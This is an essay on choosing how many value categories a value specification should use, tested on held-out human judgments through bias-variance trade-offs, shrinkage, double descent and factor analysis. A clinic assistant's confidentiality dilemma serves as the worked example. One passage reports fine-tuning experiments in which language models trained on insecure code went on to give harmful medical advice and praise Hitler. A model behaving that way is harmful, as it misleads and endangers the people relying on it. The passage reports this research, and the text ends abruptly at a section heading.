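# Choosing how many value categories to use by testing them on held-out human judgments

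## Value categories and held-out judgments

A value specification states, in words or numbers, what a system should count as good or bad and how much each thing counts. Examples include the constitutions and model specs that AI companies write for their language models, and a table of numbers that a planning program adds up. Anyone writing a specification has to divide values into categories, which can be coarse or fine. One author might use a single heading for harm, while another lists injury, deception and breach of confidence separately. A division that is too coarse misses distinctions that people make, while one that is too fine reflects quirks of the examples the author had in mind. An author can compare divisions statistically by fitting each one to human judgments about some situations and seeing which best predicts people's judgments about other situations.

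Researchers usually choose the number of categories without testing it on held-out judgments. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote test dilemmas from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models express in ordinary use. To compare models, they used 26 broader categories, which seemed fine enough and still left plenty of scenarios in each. That is a sensible way to keep samples large enough, but it doesn't show whether 26 categories predict human judgments better than 10 or 200 would. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, ask that the values used to train a model be fine-grained enough to give real guidance and also generalize to new situations. Past some point, making values more fine-grained probably makes them generalize less well,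 and their list of criteria does not specify where that point is.

### From the features of a case to a predicted judgment

A *case* is a situation or dilemma that people judge. A *value category* is one kind of consideration that a specification treats as a unit, such as fairness or physical harm. A *scheme* is a complete set of categories and the rules for assigning a case's features to them. *Granularity* is how finely a scheme divides values, and its first measure is the number of categories, K.

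Categories turn into a prediction by way of *weights*, the numbers that say how much each category counts. If $x_k$ is the amount of category $k$ in a case and $w_k$ is its weight, the predicted judgment is the weighted sum

$$\hat{y} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Kx_K$$

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) applies this idea to the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which visitors choose whom a driverless car should spare. The dilemmas include twenty kinds of character. A grid of zeros and ones records which abstract features each character has, such as female, elderly or non-human. The model gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights to get the value of an outcome.

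Suppose an AI assistant handles messages for a clinic. A patient has told it something in confidence, and it must decide whether to tell his wife. People rate revealing the secret from −5 (clearly wrong) to +5 (clearly right). Harm from keeping the secret counts as positive, since it is a reason to reveal it, and harm from revealing the secret counts as negative. All the numbers in this example are invented.

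In case A, the patient has a serious infection and will do nothing to protect his wife. In case B, the infection was cured long ago, but his wife asks the assistant directly whether he ever had it, and the assistant can keep the secret only by lying to her.

| | Injury | Deception | Breach of confidence | "Harm" as one category | People's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | +3 | 0 | −2 | +1 | +4 |
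| Case B | 0 | +3 | −2 | +1 | −1 |

### When the scheme is too coarse

Under the single category "harm", both cases come to +1, so the two predictions will be identical whatever weight the author picks. But people think revealing is right in A and mildly wrong in B. The best weight is 1.5, which predicts +1.5 for both and misses each by 2.5. Asking more people or using a better fitting method would not help. This is *underfitting*, which is error that arises because a scheme cannot express distinctions people make.

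Philosophers have long argued against one another's theories with pairs of acts that a theory scores the same but people judge differently. In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, W. D. Ross imagines that he could do equal good by keeping a promise or by helping someone to whom he had promised nothing. He would keep the promise without hesitation, but a scheme whose only category is "amount of good" scores the two acts the same.

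The pattern also appears in survey data. Heaton and Chico (2015), in *Attitudes towards the sharing of genetic information with at-risk relatives*, asked 955 staff and students at the University of Sheffield whether a relative's interest in knowing about an inherited disease should override the confidentiality of the person who took the genetic test. Each respondent saw four vignettes from a bank of 54. For a serious but non-fatal disease, where the test result raises the relative's risk from 1 to 2 percent, Heaton and Chico estimate that 43 percent of the British public would put the relative first if the disease is unpreventable, and 62 percent if it is preventable. Severity and risk are the same in both cases, so a scheme based only on severity and risk gives them the same score. The respondents were volunteers from a single university, reweighted to resemble the country, so the two percentages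 are rough. The difference between them seems more reliable because the survey assigned the vignettes at random.

An author could fairly reply that "harm" should have meant harm that telling would prevent. That change would repair the scheme without adding a category. K is therefore only a first measure of granularity, which also depends on the assignment rules.

The reply works less well against Olivari, Muñoz Sastre and colleagues (2011), in *Breaking Patient Confidentiality*, who put something very close to the clinic's question to 207 people in Chile and set the answers beside those of 161 people from an earlier French study. Everyone rated the same 48 vignettes. In each, a doctor phones a patient's wife to tell her that her husband has a sexually transmitted disease. The vignettes vary five things:

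- how severe the disease is
- whether the husband means to protect his wife
- whether he means to tell her himself
- how long the doctor talked with him
- whether the doctor first consulted a specialist

For the largest group, 259 of the 368 people, the husband's intention to protect his wife mattered most, followed by his intention to tell her. Severity came third, and the call to a specialist had almost the same effect. Calling a specialist neither prevents an injury nor deceives anyone, so neither the one-category scheme nor the three-category scheme has a category for it. Even the three-category scheme would therefore underfit these judgments.

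The same data give some support to the weighted sum. Within the large group, the effects of the five factors were close to additive, except that the time spent talking counted for more when the husband would not protect his wife. But 33 people found the phone call unacceptable in every vignette and 40 found it acceptable in every one, so no weights on the circumstances will describe their judgments.

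### When the scheme is too fine

Splitting "harm" into three categories removes the trouble with cases A and B, but two cases are too few to determine three weights. Weights of 2 for injury, 1/3 for deception and 1 for breach of confidence reproduce both ratings exactly, as do weights of 8/3, 1 and 2, and weights of 5/3, 0 and 1/2. For a case C, with a slight risk of injury (+1) and a very intimate secret (−3), the three sets predict −1, −3.3 and +0.2, so they disagree on whether revealing the secret is right. Three categories may well still be the correct number for this problem.

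More cases would fix that, provided the author does not keep adding categories to match. Suppose the clinic's authors have twelve cases, and the three categories account for nine. In the tenth, people wanted the secret kept although injury was likely. The patient happened to be a retired nurse, so the authors add a category for loyalty to carers. They add one category each for the eleventh and twelfth cases in the same way. All twelve are now explained, because each new category applies to exactly one case and is given whatever weight makes the prediction match people's judgments. But few people may have rated the nurse's case, or its wording may have put them off. The new categories usually don't apply to a thirteenth case, so they leave its prediction unchanged. If the thirteenth patient is also a nurse, the prediction shifts by an amount that came from one odd set of answers. This error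 is called *overfitting*, and it arises because a scheme or its weights follow accidents of the cases it was built on.

In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers suggests that academic ethics may routinely overfit its principles to intuitions about particular cases. The main example is the literature on the trolley problem, which asks when one may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. When a principle implies an unwelcome verdict on a new variant, its author revises the principle to fit. The variants become elaborate. In the philosopher Frances Kamm's Tractor Case, a tractor is also heading for the five, and the body of the one person hit by the trolley will stop it. Powers would judge a moral model by cases generated from one simple rule, such as "harm one to save many", and would sometimes accept that the model doesn't explain a case like Kamm's. Hanson similarly argues in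 *Why health is not special* that the more error one expects in people's intuitions, the simpler the principles one should prefer.

Researchers can still learn from puzzling cases. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) starts from a simple model of Moral Machine choices and looks at dilemmas it predicts badly. In one cluster, a person was crossing the road illegally and a pet was crossing legally. The model predicted that people would save the pet, but they overwhelmingly saved the human. The researchers therefore added a new principle to the model, humans over animals. It covers a whole class of dilemmas, and few people would call it an accident. Yet the clinic's authors followed the same procedure with the nurse, looking at the misses and then adding something. Researchers can't tell from the misses alone whether an addition reflects a general principle or an accident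 of those cases, so they need to test it on fresh ones.

### Held-out judgments and the four uses of cases

A *held-out judgment* is a human judgment on a case that researchers did not use in making whatever they are testing, whether that is the categories, the weights or the choice between schemes. Holding a case out is harder than it sounds, because there are four ways to use one.

The clinic's authors read some cases while drawing up their categories. These are the *design cases*, and a case counts as used once they have read it. After fixing a scheme, they estimate its weights on *fitting cases*. If they have drawn up several schemes, they compare them on *selection cases*, which they held out of both earlier steps. The winning scheme's score on these cases tends to overstate how well it predicts, because the best of ten schemes, for example, comes top partly through luck. So the authors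 keep back a last batch, the *test cases*, and use it once, after the choice, to estimate how well the chosen scheme predicts.

*Morality is Contextual* (2025) first groups scenarios by how people judged them. A language model then describes what the scenarios in each group have in common, which yields a list of yes-or-no features, and a fitting routine gives each feature a weight. To check the predictions, the researchers run 25 rounds, holding out two scenarios in each. Leaving those scenarios out of the fitting tests the weights, but it tests the features too only if the grouping and description are also redone without them. Otherwise the held-out scenarios have already helped shape the features, and the score will probably be somewhat too good.

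### What people judge and what a system should do

Held-out testing shows which scheme of value categories best predicts people's judgments. That result helps decide which scheme should guide a system, but doesn't settle the question on its own.

Powers doubts that ethicists can hold cases back, because it is unclear how they would choose which ones and whether they have enough good ones to spare. Powers adds that a forecaster can check a forecast against the weather, whereas nobody can check whether one really ought to turn the trolley. These doubts seem right if the target is moral truth, but they are much weaker if the target is what people judge, because predictions can then be checked against people's actual judgments. Heaton and Chico, for example, collected views on 3,820 scenarios in three months with an online form.

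The easier target has a drawback, which one of Powers's own examples illustrates. Kant held that one must treat every person as an end, which rules out unequal marriage, yet he also held that husbands are superior to wives. Powers treats the second claim as an extra parameter, added to match the opinions of the day, and calls the result overfitted. It may not be overfitted by the definition used here. The extra parameter would very likely have predicted held-out judgments from Kant's neighbours well, for example about women's earnings or women in public office, and so passed the test despite being wrong.

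People's judgments can also conflict. Olivari and colleagues found that six of seven French physicians considered breaking confidentiality unacceptable in every vignette, compared with one of ten Chilean physicians. The samples are tiny, but the difference matches the two countries' professional codes. A scheme fitted to the French physicians' judgments would put nearly all its weight on confidentiality. It might predict other French physicians' judgments very well, but that would not be a reason to prefer the French code.

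Held-out results are still relevant to which categories an author writes into the specification. If people keep drawing a distinction on fresh cases, as they seem to with preventable and unpreventable disease, an author should have a reason for leaving it out. An author should also have a reason for including a category that never improves a prediction, and there may be a good one. For example, perhaps one in a thousand messages to the clinic's assistant comes from a patient at risk of suicide. A category for that risk would barely improve the held-out score, but most authors would still want it in the specification.

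## Why too few and too many categories both raise error

Underfitting and overfitting both cause wrong predictions on new cases, so an author can measure them on the same scale. *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) derives a formula that splits expected error into one part due to rigidity and another due to oversensitivity to the sample. The paper is about neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many weights, but the algebra holds for anything fitted to data, including a list of value categories.

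### Bias, variance and noise

Take a case $x$, and let $y$ be the rating that one randomly chosen person gives it. Let $g$ be the average rating that everyone would give it. The clinic's authors fit their scheme to a set of cases and get a prediction $f$. If they had happened to collect other cases, they would have got a somewhat different prediction, so let $\bar f$ be the average prediction over all the sets of that size they might have collected. The miss on one rating is then the sum of three gaps:

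$$y - f = (y - g) + (g - \bar f) + (\bar f - f)$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross products. The first gap averages zero because $g$ is the average rating, and the last averages zero because $\bar f$ is the average prediction. The middle gap is a fixed number for a given case. The new rater had no influence on the fitting cases either, so the first and last gaps are independent. All three cross products therefore average zero, which leaves

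$$E[(y-f)^2] = \underbrace{E[(y-g)^2]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{(g-\bar f)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{E[(f-\bar f)^2]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Noise is the disagreement among people about a case, and no scheme can remove it. Bias, which here does not mean prejudice, is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions from many fits, each to a new sample of cases. Variance measures how much the prediction depends on which cases are in the sample.

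Geman and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with two extreme methods. One repeats whatever rating it saw for a given case. It has no bias on that case, but its prediction includes all the noise in that rating. The other ignores the data and gives an answer fixed in advance, so it has no variance but probably a great deal of bias. An author choosing the number of categories is looking for a point between them.

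### How error changes with the number of categories

The arithmetic is simplest when each case falls into exactly one of K equally common categories. The weighted sum then reduces to one weight, and the best estimate of that weight is the average rating of the cases in that category that were used for fitting. Each case also has its own true weight $g$, the average rating that everyone would give it.

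With unlimited data, a category's weight would settle at the average of the true weights inside it, and its error on each case would be the distance between that case's true weight and the average. The squared bias is therefore the variance of the true weights inside the category. The single category "harm" was off by 2.5 on each of the clinic's cases A and B, so its squared bias on them was 6.25.

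For the variance, suppose the authors have $n$ fitting cases, each with one person's rating, and the noise variance is $\sigma^2$. Each category gets about $n/K$ cases. An average of that many ratings has variance $\sigma^2$ divided by $n/K$, so

$$\text{expected squared error} \approx \sigma^2 + B_K + \frac{\sigma^2 K}{n}$$

where $B_K$ is the squared bias with K categories. Adding sensible categories lowers $B_K$ and raises the last term.

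In this invented example, the noise variance is 1. The columns for the three sample sizes give squared bias plus variance. Including the noise would add 1 to every entry.

| K | Squared bias | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.401 | 0.4001 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.154 | 0.1504 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.070 | 0.0610 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.050 | 0.0320 |
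| 54 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.074 | 0.0254 |

With 100 cases, 10 categories predict best. With 1,000 cases the best number is 20, and with 10,000 it is 54. Going from 10 categories to 20 removes 0.03 of squared bias and adds 10/n of variance, where n is the number of cases, so it lowers error once n passes about 333. Going from 20 to 54 removes 0.01 of squared bias and adds 34/n of variance, so it lowers error only with more than 3,400 cases.

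The right number of categories depends on the amount of data as well as on what people value. Even if people drew 54 distinctions, an author with only 100 cases would predict their judgments better with 10 categories. Geman and colleagues argue more generally that, with a fixed sample, a simple model can predict better than a flexible one even if the simple model can't express the truth. Researchers modelling Moral Machine choices have also found that the best model changes with the sample size.

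The differences between schemes may be hard to see in practice. With 100 cases, the expected squared error on single ratings is 1.16 for 10 categories and 1.19 for four. These errors are close because disagreement among raters makes up most of each.

The formula also leaves out that a category's weight depends partly on which cases happened to fall into it, so the variance is really $(\sigma^2 + B_K)K/n$. Including this wouldn't change the winner in any column, but it affects how to spend a rating budget. If the budget pays for 1,000 ratings and there are 10 categories, the variance is about 0.011 with 1,000 cases rated once each, and about 0.022 with 50 cases rated by 20 people each. The second variance is higher because extra raters average out disagreement about the same 50 cases but don't reduce the variance from differences between cases. New cases are therefore usually more useful than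 extra raters for choosing K.

### When a single split pays

Authors rarely refine a whole scheme at once. More often they consider whether to split a single category, such as dividing "breach of confidence" into medical secrets and all other secrets.

Suppose the two halves are equally common, their true weights differ by $\delta$, and each half has $m$ fitting cases. If the authors keep one category, its weight settles midway between the halves and misses each by $\delta/2$. The squared bias is $\delta^2/4$, and the variance from $2m$ ratings is $\sigma^2/2m$. If they split the category, that bias disappears, but each weight now depends on only $m$ ratings and has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Splitting lowers the error when

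$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m} < \frac{\delta^2}{4} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2m}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad m > \frac{2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, each half needs more than 50 cases. At exactly 50, both options have an error of 0.02. Halving $\delta$ quadruples that threshold.

Heaton and Chico's survey on genetic information is a realistic example. If "put the relative first" counts as 1 and any other answer as 0, the gap they found between preventable and unpreventable disease gives a $\delta$ of 0.19, and $\sigma^2$ is about 0.24. The rule requires about 14 answers in each half. Even if their rough percentages overstate the difference by a factor of two, about 55 answers in each half would be enough, so adding a category for preventability takes little data.

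The quantity $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/m}$ is the standard error of the estimated difference between the halves, or the typical size of its error. A split reduces error on average when the true difference is larger than one standard error. Researchers usually call a difference significant only when it is about two standard errors or more, so an author who splits only on significant differences will probably keep some categories too broad. But the author sees only the estimated difference, which exceeds one standard error about a third of the time even when the true difference is zero.

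### Shrinkage

An author doesn't have to choose between merging two categories and treating them as unrelated. *Shrinkage* keeps the fine category but pulls its weight towards the average of the broader category it belongs to. If the fine category's average rating is $\hat w$ and the broad category's is $w_0$, the shrunken weight is

$$w_0 + c\,(\hat w - w_0)$$

Setting $c$ to 0 merges the fine category into the broad one, and setting it to 1 is a full split.

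To find the best value in between, suppose the true fine weights are scattered around $w_0$ with variance $\tau^2$, and the fine category has $m$ cases. Shrinking removes a fraction $1-c$ of the category's real difference from the broad average, which costs $(1-c)^2\tau^2$ on average. It also keeps a fraction $c$ of the sampling error, which costs $c^2\sigma^2/m$. The sum of these two costs is smallest at

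$$c = \frac{m}{m + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

Take $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\tau^2 = 0.04$, so that fine weights typically differ from the broad one by 0.2. Then $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ is 25, and shrinkage has the same effect as adding 25 imaginary cases rated exactly at the broad average. These are the expected squared errors, assuming that the authors have enough cases to know the broad average well:

| Cases in the fine category | c | Merged | Fully split | Shrunken |
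|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.033 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

Suppose "breach of confidence" averages −1.0, and medical secrets within it average −2.2. The author should use −1.2 for medical secrets if that second figure comes from five cases, and about −1.96 if it comes from 100. Authors can therefore use a longer list than the K/n formula allows, because a fine category with few cases behaves almost like part of its parent.

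Shrinkage reduces variance by adding bias. Geman and colleagues describe the same tradeoff in smoothing, which combines nearby examples and so blurs sharp peaks and valleys. Waters and Honenberger (2024) caution in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* that the choice of bias matters a great deal, since a badly chosen one can add more error than it removes. In a value scheme, this makes the choice of parent category important. Suppose "lying to spare someone's feelings" is filed under deception, which averages −3, and five cases of such lies average −0.5. Shrinkage toward the deception average turns −0.5 into about −2.6. If people think of these lies mainly as kindness, it would have been better to leave the estimate alone.

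They also caution that added bias is only worth having for the variance it removes. An author who can get the same low variance with less bias, for example by collecting more cases, should do so. The factor $c$ then moves towards 1 automatically.

The formula also treats every fine category as an ordinary member of its family, which is dangerous for rare and serious ones. If messages from suicidal patients deserve a weight 3 points away from their parent category's, but the authors have only two such cases, shrinkage with these numbers will on average keep only 0.2 of the 3 points. An author with an independent reason for such a category should probably set its weight by hand.

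### Models with more weights than cases

The table for K suggests that prediction gets steadily worse once a scheme has too many categories. This seems to conflict with modern machine learning, where networks with enough weights to fit every training example exactly still predict new examples well. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) propose a longer curve, called *double descent*, that covers both situations.

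One experiment varied the number of features in a model trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The model adds up randomly generated wave-shaped features. Below 10,000 features, the error on new images first fell and then rose as the number grew, as the classical theory predicts. With 10,000 features, one for each image, the model fitted the training images perfectly but was useless for classifying new ones. With still more features, the error fell again and ended up lower than its earlier minimum.

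The peak occurs because the weights have to match noise exactly. When one case can involve several categories, such as injury and deception, the variance grows faster than K/n. If the amounts of each category in a case follow independent normal distributions, the variance is $\sigma^2K/(n-K-1)$. With $n = 100$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, it is 0.11 for 10 categories, 1.2 for 54 and 10 for 90.

When there are more features than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly. Belkin and colleagues choose the set whose squares have the smallest sum. Adding features provides more sets to choose from, including some with smaller weights and a smoother fitted curve, which improves prediction when the true relationship is also smooth. In a small illustration, they fit ten points with 40 features and then with 4,000. The measure of the weights' size falls from about 695 to about 159,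 and the curve becomes visibly smoother.

Very flexible models can thus depart from the simple U-shaped error curve if they have more weights than examples and the fitting method favours the right kind of simplicity. I doubt this helps someone writing a list of value categories.

There are nearly always fewer value categories than cases used for fitting, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that classical theory describes that situation well. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) likewise places the second fall in error where weights outnumber observations.

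An author also can't get past that point just by making the list longer. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) re-examines an experiment in which Belkin and colleagues used decision trees. A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort each case into exactly one final group, called a leaf, so it closely resembles a scheme of separate categories. A tree trained on $n$ cases can't have more than $n$ leaves, so to keep adding weights, Belkin and colleagues switched to averaging the predictions of more and more trees.

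Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves in a tree separately from the number of trees they averaged. Adding leaves to a single tree reduced the error at first, after which it either rose or levelled off, while averaging more trees reduced the error until it levelled off. The second descent appeared only where the experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and they could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

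The clinic's equivalent would be to draw up 200 schemes and average their predictions. Averaging them might well predict better than any single scheme, but people would find it hard to read or argue about a specification made of 200 lists.

Suppose an author wrote more categories than cases anyway. *The smallest weights that fit* would give zero to any separate category without a fitting case, so the scheme would have nothing to offer on fresh cases of that kind. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives a formula for a related model, in which the features are independent and equally spread and K exceeds $n$. Leaving noise aside, the expected error tends to

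$$\|w\|^2\left(1-\frac{n}{K}\right) + \frac{\sigma^2 n}{K-n}$$

where $\|w\|^2$ is the sum of the squared true weights. If that sum is 4 and $\sigma^2$ is 1, the error is about 10.4 when K is 1.1 times $n$, and 3 when K is twice $n$. It then climbs back to 3.7 at ten times $n$ and approaches 4, which is the error from predicting zero for every case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reports the same limit and warns against concluding that larger models always generalize better.

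Shrinkage also removes much of the reason to look for a second descent in error. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that researchers no longer expect double descent when they suitably regularize the weights, and that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. It would matter more to authors who replaced the list of categories with a large network trained directly on the ratings.

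### Error in the categories themselves

The K/n formula covers error in the weights. It assumes that the authors fixed their categories before seeing the fitting cases, but the clinic's authors added a category for loyalty to carers after seeing them. *The Effective Number of Parameters* makes a similar distinction for neural networks, between searching for an architecture and finding good weights for it. The architecture search can't cover every possibility, so it relies on rules of thumb.

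An invented example shows how much error a search can add. The authors have 100 cases, a noise variance of 1, and 20 yes-or-no features such as "the patient is a nurse" or "the message arrived at night". Each feature divides the cases in half, the features are independent, and none of them affects people's judgments. If the authors had picked one feature in advance and split on it, the needless split would have added 0.01 to the expected squared error, as the formula implies. Instead they check all 20 and split on the one with the largest difference between its halves. That difference will typically be about 0.42, or just over two standard errors, and it is entirely due to chance. Each half's weight is then off by a further 0.21, which adds about 0.045 to the squared error. The final scheme has only one extra category, but because of the search, that category adds more than four times as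 much error as the formula implies. Authors therefore need to compare schemes on cases they did not use to design those schemes.

Poorly chosen categories can also add bias that more fitting cases won't remove. The squared biases in the table for K assumed that each longer list added useful distinctions. Twenty categories that divide injuries by body part could easily predict worse than four that separate injury, deception, breach of confidence and the patient's intentions. Geman and colleagues conclude that the fundamental difficulties in neural modelling concern representation more than learning, and write that "dedicated machines are harder to build but easier to train". A short list of the right categories is likewise easier to fit, but finding it takes knowledge that the fitting procedure doesn't supply.

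### Whether values must have few dimensions

Some people who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want) make a stronger case for few categories. They argue that a machine can learn human values from behaviour only if those values have few dimensions, meaning that a handful of underlying quantities settle most judgments. They think human values may be like this because the brain has to compress its many concerns before they can steer behaviour. On this view, people's inconsistencies are an expected result of the compression, which also makes their values easier to learn.

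The numerical part of the argument uses a theorem by Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a program that watches an expert and tries to do equally well by the expert's own standards. The program doesn't know those standards, but it assumes that they are a weighted sum of K known features, much like the sum that predicts a judgment from value categories. To fall short of the expert by no more than $\epsilon$, with a probability of failure of at most $p$, it is enough for the program to see

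$$N \ge \frac{2K}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2K}{p}$$

demonstrations. Here $\gamma$ says how much the next moment counts compared with the present one. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $p = 0.05$, the formula gives about 21 billion demonstrations for 1,000 features and about 120 million for 10. Supporters of the argument conclude that values with 1,000 dimensions would be hopeless to learn, while values with 10 might be manageable.

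But the argument depends on how many demonstrations are necessary, and the theorem gives only a sufficient number. A program might manage with far fewer. The figure of 21 billion also depends heavily on the other settings. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the total reward can be as high as 100, so $\epsilon = 0.1$ allows a shortfall of only a thousandth of the maximum. If a shortfall of a tenth of the maximum is acceptable, the figure for 1,000 features drops to about 2 million.

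Abbeel and Ng's experiments needed much less data than the formula suggests. In a grid world with 64 features, their program came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, whereas the formula with the strict settings above gives about a billion. In a driving simulator with 15 features, it learned each of five driving styles from a single two-minute drive, although the researchers judged its success by eye. The grid world does support a weaker version of the argument, because the program needed fewer demonstrations when the researchers told it which features mattered. So values are easier to learn when they have fewer dimensions, but nobody has used this theorem to show that they are impossible to learn when they have many.

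Supporters also point to experiments in which language models trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, went on to give harmful medical advice and praise Hitler. Researchers could often control this behaviour through one or a few directions in a model's internal activity. This might mean the model represents good and evil along very few dimensions.

Critics reply that having few dimensions doesn't make a description short. A direction for "good" works only because the rest of the model already encodes what is good. A model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but no one could explain elephants to a stranger with one number. Supporters accept this but answer that the description has a limited length, since a model of about eight gigabytes holds a decent approximation of goodness along with everything else it encodes. That seems right, though eight gigabytes is still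 far more than anyone could write down as a specification.

Abbeel and Ng's theorem doesn't cover the length of the description, because it takes the features as given. Syed and Schapire make the same assumption for a later algorithm in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. Abbeel and Ng remark that the true reward in driving may be something like personal happiness, which is easy to say in English but hard to compute from the state of the road. A scheme whose only category is "happiness" needs just one weight, and almost all the difficulty is in assigning cases to that category. "Breach of confidence" also takes a single weight, but the clinic's authors must still decide whether it applies when the wife already suspects, when the patient has told a friend, or when he has since died.

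## Drawing up candidate schemes from coarse to fine

To find the right number of categories, an author needs several schemes to compare. The most useful set is *nested*, meaning each finer scheme splits some categories of the coarser one and leaves the others unchanged. The clinic's authors might begin with "harm", split it into injury, deception and breach of confidence, and then split breach of confidence into medical secrets and other secrets, which would give them schemes with one, three and four categories.

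### Why the schemes should be nested

Suppose each case falls into one category, and 30 of 100 held-out cases involve a breach of confidence. Separating medical secrets from other breaches of confidence takes the scheme from three categories to four and changes the predictions for those 30 cases only. If their average squared error drops from 1.5 to 1.3, the average over all 100 cases drops by 0.06, all of it due to that split. Researchers who split injury at the same time can check the injury cases separately, and may find that one split reduced the error while the other increased it. The effect of each split can be traced less exactly when a case can involve several categories, because refitting one weight then shifts the others a little.

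Suppose the rival scheme instead divided harm by victim, into harm to the patient, to relatives and to the public. Testing would still show which scheme predicts better, but not which distinction made the difference. Shrinkage also requires nested schemes, because every fine category must have a parent.

Qiao, Chen and Ying (2025), in *Exploratory Hierarchical Factor Analysis with an Application to Psychological Measurement*, give exact rules for nesting groups of questionnaire items. One general group contains every item. Any two groups either share no items or sit one inside the other. A group with subgroups has at least two, and they divide all its items between them. This last rule is easy to break when drawing up a value scheme. For example, adding only "medical secrets" under "breach of confidence" leaves the other secrets in an undefined category.

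### Starting from a theory

An author can start with the categories in a theory of values and split them into finer ones. Theories disagree on how many values there are. *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) mentions a list of nine values for consumer research, a list of 66 for management, and an attempt to merge 12 schemes that produced 16 values.

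Kiesel and colleagues' taxonomy mostly follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges values in a circle with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. It has 54 values, such as "have privacy" and "be honest", in 20 categories, such as "security: personal". The next level up has four broad groups: openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. The top level splits everything in half, either by personal versus social focus or by growth versus self-protection. They note that the values could be split further, down to ones like "have no broken legs".

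The taxonomy is almost nested. Each of the 54 values has one parent among the 20 categories, but "have pleasure" belongs to two of the four broad groups. Conservation also includes both personally and socially focused values, so the four groups don't fit inside the personal–social division. To trace differences in score, an author could use the levels with 54, 20 and four categories, and assign "have pleasure" to only one broad group.

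A theory has the advantage that its categories don't come from the author's own cases, but authors tend to adjust a theory once they look at some cases. Kiesel and colleagues compared Schwartz's list and three others with a sample of their arguments, and added nine values. Two of these, "be logical" and "have an objective view", form a category that Schwartz doesn't have. The arguments in that sample are therefore design cases. The people who labelled the arguments later sent in 48 descriptions of values they thought were missing, such as "be fair" and "be modern". Kiesel and colleagues found that existing values covered most of them, and concluded that extending the descriptions would be better than adding values.

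### Clustering the values people name

Another approach is to ask people what mattered to them after each judgment and group their answers. A common method starts with every answer in its own group, joins the two most similar groups, and repeats this until one group is left. "Don't gossip about patients" might first join "keep medical records private", then "don't repeat what a friend tells you", and only much later "don't lie". The joins form a tree, and stopping at different points gives schemes that are automatically nested.

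The result depends on how the program measures similarity. It will usually compare the meaning of the words, but two answers belong in one category only if people give them similar weight. "Lying to spare the patient" and "lying to spare the clinic" have similar wording, but most people would probably judge them very differently. People also leave out what seems too obvious to mention, so the answers can omit an important value. Every case that prompted an answer also becomes a design case.

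### Factor analysis of judgments

Factor analysis starts with a grid of ratings, with a row for each person and a column for each case. If people who are unusually harsh about one broken confidence tend to be harsh about others, the method explains this by an unobserved quantity called a *factor*. Each column has a *loading*, which measures how strongly the factor affects it. Haslbeck points out in *Selecting the Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis* that adding factors always improves the fit to the grid, so an author can't use that fit to choose the number.

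Haslbeck and van Bork choose the number of factors by prediction. A model with a given number of factors implies a formula for predicting each column of the data from the others. They fit the model to some of the people, use the formula on the rest, and pick the number of factors with the smallest error. Haslbeck's worked example uses the scores of 301 people on 19 cognitive tests, which theory groups into four abilities. Among models with one to ten factors, the four-factor model had the lowest error. Haslbeck had left out five other tests that belonged to a possible fifth factor, so the example shows that the method can recover an expected answer. In *Estimating the Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2024), the method slightly outperformed established ones on simulated data, where the true number is known.

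Researchers can also hold out other parts of the grid. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) splits the individual answers at random into five parts and predicts each part from the other four. In *Double Cross Validation for the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*, Zeng, Xia and Zhang (2019) warn that most methods of this kind are prone to overfitting. Their own method holds out rows first and then columns.

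The columns matter more to someone writing a specification, because the system will have to handle new cases. Factor analysis is of limited help with these, since a new case has no loadings until people have rated it. The writer therefore still has to work out what each factor means and write a rule for assigning cases to it.

Factor analysis also relies on differences between people, so it may miss values they share. If everyone lowers their rating by 3 points when a patient gets injured, injury produces no such differences and therefore no factor. An author who relied on the factors alone would leave out one of the most important categories.

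The factors also don't necessarily form a nested series, since the five factors of one solution may cut across the four factors of another. Qiao and colleagues avoid this by building the tree from the top down, looking for subgroups within each group already found. They choose the subgroups with an information criterion, a formula that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters, rather than by testing predictions on held-out data.

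### The ValueEval arguments

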